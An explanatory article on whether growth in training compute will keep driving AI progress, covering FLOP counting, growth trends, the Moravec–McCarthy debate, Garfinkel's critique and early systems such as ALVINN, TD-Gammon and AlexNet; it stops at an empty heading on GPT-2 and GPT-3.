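# Whether growing computing power can keep driving AI progress, and what results on modest hardware show

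## What computing power means in AI and how fast it has grown

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation used to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Developers of leading systems have increased the compute they use four- to fivefold every year since about 2010, and many researchers see this growth as the main cause of AI's progress. Others give more credit to better methods. Both groups cite the same history, in which several AI systems did things that informed people did not expect while running on machines that are small by today's standards. They disagree about whether machines thousands of times larger should bring more such surprises.

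### Counting calculation

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, pictures people with pocket calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. Everyone on Earth, pressing once a second without sleep, would need about 22 days to match what one recent Nvidia chip does in a second. Researchers therefore write totals as powers of ten and compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than 10²⁴, or 100 times as large.

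The total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, is the number of chips times their speed in FLOP per second times the seconds they run. Leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 95 days at full speed would come to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true total was lower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. By Suleyman's figures, processing speed per chip has recently risen about eightfold, but the rate at which memory delivers data has risen only about fourfold, so chips still spend time waiting.

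The amount of work in one FLOP also varies with the precision of the numbers used. Developers once trained models with 32-bit numbers and now often use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which chips can process faster, so part of the rise in chip speeds comes from less precise arithmetic.

### What the calculation does

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

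Loss is the model's average error on data that the developer kept out of training, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it was one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Many researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the loss (2 and 4 in these examples), so log-perplexity is the same as loss.

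In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. The differences look small, but GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasts based on compute are therefore far more reliable for loss than for what a model will be able to do.

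Loss also covers only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but the stage can have a large effect. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o1, had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index that combines many tests, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

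A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to fit it to its data. Running the finished model takes inference compute, and the trial runs that a developer makes before and alongside the final training run take experiment compute. A developer has to divide its chips among all three. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated, according to Transformer, that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months, which in You's view would have been irresponsible for a company that also had to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run, meaning one for a model at the leading edge, uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips while it lasts. The study also projects that a model's lifetime inference compute will roughly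 equal its training compute.

### The growth record

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) is the standard history of training compute, covering 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which suggests that researchers mostly relied on new generations of machines for more compute. After the arrival of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, the doubling time dropped to about six months.

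| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21.3 months | 1.5× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2022 | 72 milestone systems of ordinary size | 5.7 months | 4.3× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Late 2015–2022 | 16 unusually large systems | 9.9 months | 2.3× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× | Epoch AI |

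The unusually large systems begin with AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2015. Large companies had started to pay for training runs 10 to 100 times bigger than was normal at the time. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked these systems by intuition, and that the group's slower growth in computing power may be noise.

Estimates of how fast compute has grown depend heavily on how an analyst groups the systems. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero from 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both results to small samples and to assuming one trend where there were two.

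Later estimates are near the faster end of the 2022 findings. Epoch AI estimates that computing power has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a factor of five a year for frontier language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly factor is four to six, which compounds over six years to a range of about 4,000-fold to nearly 47,000-fold.

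Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now works at Microsoft, says training compute rose a trillionfold, from 10¹⁴ FLOP for early deep learning models around 2010 to over 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest models of 2025. That is more than sixfold growth a year, faster than either Epoch figure. His figure is probably higher because he compares a model that was modest for its time with the most expensive runs any company had made, so it includes the jump in budgets around 2015 as well as the steady trend.

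### Money, cheaper chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by spending more on chips, getting more calculations per second for each dollar, or training for longer. These factors multiply, so training compute can grow faster than any one of them. Suppose a company spends twice as much on chips as it did a year ago, each dollar buys 1.5 times the speed, and the training run lasts 1.5 times as long. Its training compute has then grown by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5.

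Measured values are similar to those in the example. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's breakdown of annual growth for frontier models since 2018: 1.7 times as many chips, runs 1.5 times as long, and chips 1.4 times as fast. This breakdown counts chips, whereas the example counts dollars. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a slightly lower figure for run length, about 1.4. Heffernan's three numbers multiply to only 3.6, less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute for language models since 2020. The two estimates cover different periods and sets of models, so the breakdown is a better guide to the relative size of each factor than to total growth.

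Multiplying growth in training cost by growth in performance per dollar gives another estimate of how fast training compute has grown. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The product is 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth. The cost figure already accounts for longer training runs, since using a chip for twice as long costs about twice as much. The two rates may not cover the same years, and performance per dollar rose unevenly. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

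The amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which alone would have kept training compute growing at its pre-2010 pace. The rest, around three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending, and how long spending can keep rising is a separate question from how fast chips improve. Chip counts illustrate the change. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained on two graphics chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026).

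### The newest models

Developers now usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, so most recent figures are estimates by outsiders. The largest run in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026 is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra has no published total. Infobae reports that its training run lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for the duration. If the chips were as fast as Nvidia's B200, which Suleyman lists at 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, 100,000 of them could have done at most about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. Time spent waiting for data would lower the real figure by an unknown amount.

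New AI models do not always use more computing power than older ones. Epoch AI estimates in Transformer that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

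"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, and Ryan Greenblatt earlier speculated, in a passage that *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes, that one of them, Claude Mythos, took around 10²⁷ FLOP. These are guesses, whereas McCandlish's statement comes from the company itself. The statement also serves a policy aim, since Anthropic wants the threshold at which regulation applies to large developers lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. But publishing it also had a downside for Anthropic, and it fits what happened with GPT-5, in that the size of the largest run has become a poor guide to which model is best.

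According to 凤凰网, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have lately contributed more to capability than larger training runs have. The usual measure of an algorithmic improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 5 × 10²³, the gain is 2. The developer can use half the compute to reach the same loss, or use the full 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the loss that the old method would have reached with twice as much. The gain can vary with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method's gain is 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵.

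Gains from algorithms multiply with growth in compute. Suleyman cites research in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes algorithms about 2.8 times more efficient each year. If compute also grows fivefold in that year, the combined effect equals a fourteenfold increase in compute with the old algorithms. But the two are not fully separate. Epoch AI points to some evidence that developers need growing compute to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, machine-generated training data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

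## The argument from results on modest hardware to more to come

The argument that larger machines will bring further surprises has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems that used little compute by today's standards did things that informed people did not expect.
2. Compute was among the causes.
3. The compute available to developers will grow by further orders of magnitude.
4. Over that range, more compute will go on producing unexpected abilities.

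Conclusion: further unexpected abilities are likely.

The usual examples of the first premise include TD-Gammon (a backgammon program from the early 1990s), AlexNet and GPT-3. The argument is inductive, so even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only probable.

The first two premises are compatible, because a machine that is small by today's standards may have been large for its time, so a result on a small machine can still have depended on compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which was a lot for a research project but very little for a government. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on more text but hardly changed the design. The pair is therefore good evidence that compute was a cause of the improvement.

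If the premises hold, surprises will come, but nobody can use the premises to predict which abilities will appear or when, because they don't include how much compute an ability needs. Surprise also depends on what people expect, so if forecasters learn to expect more from each increase in compute, the same abilities will surprise fewer of them.

### General methods and scale

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known historical case for the second premise. Sutton, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. Available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so a researcher who wants results soon will build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, then stops helping. Meanwhile, computation becomes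 far cheaper, and programs that can use it overtake the hand-crafted ones. Sutton names two kinds of method that improve with compute: search, in which a program examines many possible moves or solutions, and learning.

He draws on four fields. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced detectors that researchers had designed by hand to find edges and simple shapes.

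These cases support the claim that compute was among the causes of AI progress. They are weaker evidence that more compute will keep producing progress, because Sutton chose fields in which a general method eventually won. He does not count the fields where people tried search and learning on large machines and made little progress. He also accepts that researchers had to find a way to use the computation once they had it, so ideas may also have been a cause.

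Gwern goes further with the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, training larger versions on more data is enough to produce more sophisticated behaviour. Gwern adds that new abilities appear "even at trivial-by-global-standards-scale", and estimates that a model 100 times the scale of GPT-3 would have cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project.

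The essay also offers a mechanism, using the sums in web text as an example. A network can memorise tens of thousands of answers in the space a general method of addition would take up, and memorising them is easier than learning the method. But the web contains more sums than the network can store. With enough data and training, the general method predicts the text better and takes less room than memorising, so training favours it. The network can then add numbers that were never in its data.

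A new ability of this sort may barely change the loss. Gwern compares a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" with one that guesses. The better model's loss is lower by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference. This would explain how developers can predict a model's loss and still fail to predict what it will do.

Gwern's own forecast has the same gap. It uses a formula fitted to OpenAI's models, loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much compute gives 1.24. Gwern's answer to what a model with that loss could do is "I don't know", and Gwern knows of nobody else who does.

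GPT-3 cut GPT-2's loss by roughly a quarter, not by half as Gwern writes in the essay. Gwern compares a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with 1.73 for GPT-3, but the 3.3 is a base-2 logarithm and the formula uses natural logarithms, which put GPT-2's loss at about 2.3. GPT-3's new abilities therefore came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern suggests, which makes abilities even harder to forecast from loss.

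Gwern attributes a weak form of the hypothesis to DeepMind, in which researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one at a time, and each component then improves with scale. The difference matters for the fourth premise because further surprises require only chips and data if the strong form is true, but also require new ideas if the weak form is true. GPT-3 is some evidence for the strong form. Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters, and they showed no sign of fading in GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But one more successful step is only slight evidence about machines thousands of times larger.

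### McCarthy against Moravec

Hans Moravec and John McCarthy of Stanford's AI laboratory argued about ideas and computing power in May 1976. Moravec was a doctoral student who worked on robot vision. McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", ran the laboratory.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, calculated how far the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, fell short of human vision. He assumed the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image from the eye and handles ten images a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds to do one of them on an image of a million points, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. A second estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain, gave a factor of about a million.

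Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Flight is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings once they have a machine in the air. He thought AI researchers were wasting years on clever ways to save computation, some of which might not exist. A fast machine would let them try many crude methods and improve the ones that worked.

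McCarthy replied 17 days later, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also believed that existing computers could reach that level if people programmed them well enough. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this "simply false".

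He proposed a test. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could apply all 1,000 operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, would take about nine hours. If researchers knew how to make a computer see and lacked only speed, they could leave the program running overnight and show the result in the morning.

The test is fair for a program that is already written, but it does not cover programs that learn. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The KL-10 executed 1.5 million instructions per second, so even at one FLOP per instruction, the training would have taken it about 10,000 years. Running the finished network on one picture takes about 1.5 billion FLOP, which the KL-10 could have done in 17 minutes if it had had enough memory. In this case, McCarthy was right that a 1970s machine was fast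 enough to run a good vision program, but finding one took far more power, as Moravec argued.

McCarthy (2007) still held, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, that the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He thought that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how the task works. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, did many millions of times as much computation as a human player. McCarthy thought this was because it could not break a position into parts and analyse them separately. He thought the poor play of Go programs showed the same weakness.

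Developers then solved Go by search and learning on much larger machines, as Sutton would have expected, without first working out how people divide up a position. That counts against McCarthy's view of where progress would come from. His main claim could still be true, since an efficient program may exist that nobody has found. But no experiment could rule out such a program, so the claim is of little help in forecasting.

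Moravec admitted in 1976 that computers had improved tenfold every five years while the results in AI were "embarrassingly sparse", which looks like evidence against the fourth premise. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) replies that AI researchers had not received the faster machines. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, so a typical AI program still ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

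Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs rose from a rating of 800, a beginner's level, to over 2,700, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 270 rating points for each tenfold increase, though Moravec also credits "a handful of good ideas". The contrast with the rest of AI suggests that compute contributed to the improvement, but chess is also unusually well suited to search. Chess ratings rose so steadily that they are weaker evidence for compute bringing surprises than for it bringing progress.

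Moravec's forecasts were less accurate than his diagnosis. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a million small computers within ten years, enough to match a human brain. By his own 1998 figures, a million dollars in 1990 bought about 1,000 MIPS, several hundred times less than he had predicted. His answer to McCarthy is strongest on perception. In another essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he allows that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

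Some evidence from the deep learning era favours McCarthy. OpenAI listed important results that needed little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, used about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used roughly 20,000 times as much.

Researchers also neglected easy ways to save compute. In October 2017 Stanford University started DAWNBench, a contest to train neural networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first entry for its main image-recognition task took 10 days and cost $1,112. Within a year the fastest entry took 18 minutes and cost $35. Part of the gain came from using newer chips and more of them, but on one type of machine the time fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months. Some of that reduction came from using less precise numbers, and most of the other techniques were already known. If researchers had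 been very short of compute, more of them would have adopted these techniques earlier. This inference is stronger for ordinary research than for the frontier, because by then the image task needed only about a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo's compute.

None of this refutes the second premise, which requires only that compute was one cause among others. The premise is about what actual programmers did, not what an ideal programmer could have done, which is the subject of McCarthy's claim. He conceded in 1976 that "the shortest path" to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. His doubt that existing ideas would suffice even on vastly faster machines is more damaging, because it applies to the fourth premise. Yet if he was right that old machines were fast enough, today's have far more power than a good idea would need, which computer scientists call a hardware overhang. Surprises could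 then still come suddenly, but only after someone had the necessary ideas.

### Garfinkel's inversion

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and took the trend as a reason to prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities". Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew the opposite conclusion. People already knew how much AI had improved in those six years, so if the improvement had taken far more compute than they thought, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. Compute also could not keep growing that fast, so progress should soon slow down.

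The correction is easy to calculate if compute caused all the progress and each order of magnitude contributed equally. OpenAI notes that doubling every two years would have raised compute only sevenfold, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. Compute actually rose by 5.5 orders of magnitude. Anyone who assumed the slower growth would therefore have overestimated the return on each order of magnitude by a factor of about 6.5.

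The 5.5 orders of magnitude of growth in compute so far can be compared with the further growth that developers could afford. OpenAI wrote that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned that the trend would soon become unaffordable. *On AI and Compute* (2019), a reply to Carey and Garfinkel, estimated that the largest companies could sustain it for about two and a half more years. The table assumes a starting cost of $5 million and ignores any fall in chip prices, except in the first row, which extends the trend.

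| Limit | Further growth | Orders of magnitude | Compared with the 5.5 already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 more years of the trend | 380× | 2.6 | 47% |
| All of Google's research budget, about $20 billion | 4,000× | 3.6 | 66% |
| All the world's yearly hardware spending, $1 trillion | 200,000× | 5.3 | 97% |

On these assumptions, even spending the whole world's hardware budget would have bought no more progress than was made in the six years from 2012 to 2018. After that, growth would depend on cheaper chips. If they improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, another tenfold increase would take nearly six years, whereas on OpenAI's trend it took less than one.

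Garfinkel considered this the natural reading. When spending on drug research rises but the number of new drugs does not, people worry about the field's future. He wanted to hear why AI should be different.

He was right that growth would slow. AlphaGo Zero, the last system in OpenAI's analysis, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2017, and Grok 4, the largest training run on record by mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is an increase of 3.5 orders of magnitude in nearly nine years, compared with about nine orders of magnitude if OpenAI's trend had continued. AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, so this comparison exaggerates the slowdown.

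But Garfinkel also expected that people would be "underwhelmed" by how far AI had come when growth slowed, and that has not happened. Over those 3.5 orders of magnitude, the field went from a program that played Go to models that converse and reason in steps. Better algorithms explain part of this progress. At the rate Suleyman cites, 2.8 times a year, they would have added nearly four orders of magnitude of their own. Later orders of magnitude of compute may also have contributed more than earlier ones, contrary to the assumption that all contribute equally. The record since 2018 is not enough to separate these two explanations.

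Logically, Garfinkel's point bears mainly on the third premise. Slower growth delays further orders of magnitude without ruling them out, and the argument's conclusion doesn't specify a date. A low return on each order of magnitude would make surprises rarer, but they could still be likely over a long enough period.

*On AI and Compute* questions whether anyone could measure AI's progress well enough to calculate a return. It treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so if compute is much larger than people thought, either the algorithms are worse than they thought or the capability is greater. Garfinkel's reading requires worse algorithms. The reply accepts that as the default but argues that observers in 2018 may also have underestimated what AI systems could do. In the comments, its writer agrees that Garfinkel would be right if people had a reliable scale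 running up to human level and had known roughly where AI stood on it.

In a footnote, Garfinkel describes another way to resist the inversion, but finds it hard to make convincing. Someone would have to estimate the compute needed to match a human brain, show that it will become available before growth stops, and argue that having it would be nearly enough. Past returns on compute would then matter little, because the largest gains would come near the threshold. *On AI and Compute* makes this kind of argument. By its estimate, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, had about as much compute as a blackbird's brain, so systems closer to the human level should be far more impressive. A reader objected that a blackbird is already much more impressive than AlphaZero, because it copes with the real world without being able to learn from millions of practice rounds. If the two have similar compute,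 AlphaZero's algorithms must be poor, which leads back to Garfinkel's conclusion.

Developers have since passed several of these thresholds. Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He estimated that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina, then multiplied by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. One of the A100 chips that trained GPT-4 is about three times as fast, though its speed is measured in floating-point operations, which are not quite the same as instructions. But the training took thousands of those chips several months, so the computing power needed to run a brain-sized program is a poor guide to the computation needed to produce it.

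*On AI and Compute* therefore used a training threshold of 18 years of a human brain's activity, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. It predicted a project of that size by early 2024. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if its chips ran at a third of full speed, the share OpenAI assumed in its 2018 estimates. That much compute was available on time, but it was not clearly enough to match an 18-year-old, since GPT-4 could do much of what one does with text but almost no manual tasks.

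## Early systems that surprised people on small machines

The first premise is vague about both compute and expectations. A system's compute can be modest compared with later machines, with what others used for the same task, or with what society could have afforded. Comparison with later machines is the weakest test, because computers keep improving and every system eventually passes it. Comparison with others working on the same task shows whether a result took unusual effort for its time, and comparison with what society could have afforded shows whether much larger systems were already possible.

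Here, a result counts as surprising if it differs from an expectation that someone recorded beforehand. Recollections don't count, because people tend to misjudge what they used to think once they know the outcome, and researchers benefit from presenting their own results as unexpected. Results can be surprisingly bad as well as surprisingly good, so a machine that does far less than its builders promised also counts.

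### A van that learned to steer

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Its main inputs were a camera image of only 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder. These fed a middle layer of 29 units, which fed 45 outputs representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction with the strongest output.

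Photographing enough real roads would have been slow, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. Training took half an hour on the Warp, a fast parallel computer. The network had about 36,600 connections, and training takes roughly six FLOP per connection for each example (two to compute the output and four to adjust the connection). Training made forty passes through the images, so it took about 10¹⁰ FLOP in total.

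On new artificial images, ALVINN chose a direction close to the right one about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny weather, at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking. Another group at the university had already driven the same course just as accurately at twice the speed with hand-written image-processing software, but that software had taken many months of tuning, labour that ALVINN saved. At a fork in the road, ALVINN tended to swing between the two branches.

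Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that an improved ALVINN could learn in under five minutes by watching a person drive, and could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour. He had already written in the first ALVINN paper that he expected dramatic increases in speed and hoped to train the network while a person drove. The improvement therefore matched the only expectation on record, which was Pomerleau's. Other people may have been astonished, but neither the first result nor the later one is a documented surprise.

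### Backgammon without a teacher

A few years later, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a network to play backgammon by having it play against itself. For each position, the network estimated the chance that White would win. The program tried every legal move, chose the one with the best estimate for the side to play, and then did the same for the other side. The network in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* started with random weights (parameters) and no knowledge of good play.

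The difficulty is that a player learns who won only at the end, after dozens of moves. Tesauro used a method by Rich Sutton called temporal difference learning, in which each estimate serves as the target for the one before it. After move t, the program changes the weights w by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k fastest, and the sum runs over all positions up to t. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ sets how strongly a correction affects earlier positions. Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move, the program raises its estimate for the position before that move. It also raises its estimates for the two positions before that one, with 0.7 and 0.49 times the strength. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 or 0) replaces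 the next estimate, so information about who won gradually spreads back to the opening.

After 200,000 games of backgammon against itself, which took two weeks on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, the best network won 66% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program. Human experts won about 75% of their games against Gammontool, and beginners about 40%. A similar network trained on more than 15,000 positions judged by human experts won only 59%. Self-play had looked unlikely to work because random players can take thousands of moves to finish a game that normally lasts 50 to 60.

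Tesauro then added inputs he had designed by hand to describe useful features of a position, such as the strength of a blockade. With these inputs and more than a month of training, the network won 73% of its games. So the strongest version, which became TD-Gammon, used human knowledge, although it learned without a teacher.

Tesauro gives no total in FLOP, but his figures allow an estimate. The larger network had about 25,000 weights, so scoring one position took about 50,000 FLOP. At 20 legal moves per turn, 55 turns per game and 300,000 games, choosing the moves took about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP. One of the A100 chips that trained GPT-4 could do that in about 0.05 seconds at full speed.

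*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) lists the program's results against some of the world's best backgammon players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. These samples are small for a game in which dice affect the outcome.

Whether this was a surprise depends on the result. In his first paper, Tesauro wrote that he had expected training from scratch to produce only a baseline for judging more sensible methods. But he reported this expectation together with the result, so it is a recollection. He also quotes an older statement that is better evidence. In 1986, a researcher named Frey wrote that nobody had found a practical way for a program to discover useful features of a game by itself, more than 25 years after the first attempts.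 Tesauro's network discovered such features without the hand-designed inputs. One of its units roughly measured who was ahead in the race, and another measured the chance of a successful attack. Frey was describing the field at the time, though, and did not predict that it would stay that way.

TD-Gammon's playing strength was less surprising. The program BKG had won a short match against the world champion in 1979, though it was the weaker player. Tesauro had also suggested in his first paper that a larger network, a deeper search and better features might together reach world-class play. Later versions, with more training and a search two half-moves deep, came close. Even so, Tesauro called the result "truly staggering" in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*.

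The clearest misjudgment was about how to play backgammon. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a bold move called slotting. In 1992 Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis, which favoured a different move. A few leading players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. A program trained on one workstation had shown that the experts were probably wrong. Because their misjudgment was about the game, it is only indirect evidence of what people expected of AI.

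### Two graphics cards and a million images

AlexNet is the best-known example of a breakthrough on cheap hardware. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it for the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The network went through 1.2 million labelled images about 90 times in five to six days, running on two Nvidia GTX 580 video-game cards. The pair cost about $600, based on Epoch AI's price of about $300 each.

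OpenAI's estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the training is plausible. Each card could do 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, so the two could have done at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in six days. The estimate implies that they ran at about 30% of full speed.

The winning entry took more compute than the usual story suggests. Its error rate of 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Training just the other five one after another on the same two cards would have taken about a month. But a single network, with an error rate of 18.2%, would also have won easily, since the runner-up's rate was 26.2%.

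The designers also made training faster on the same hardware by replacing the usual S-shaped response of each unit with max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a smaller test network, this cut the training steps needed to reach a given error by a factor of six. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without this change.

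The AlexNet paper gives earlier scores but no earlier forecasts, so the trend in scores is the best available stand-in for what people expected. On the test images from the 2010 contest, that year's winner had an error rate of 28.2%, and the best result published between then and AlexNet was 25.7%. AlexNet's error rate was 17.0%, an improvement of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the previous improvement. Two earlier scores are weak evidence of a trend, but the behaviour of rival teams also suggests that the result was a surprise. If they had expected a deep network to win by such a margin, more of them would probably have tried to build one.

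"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" said in 2012 that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and this turned out to be correct.

### The reception of GPT-2 and GPT-3

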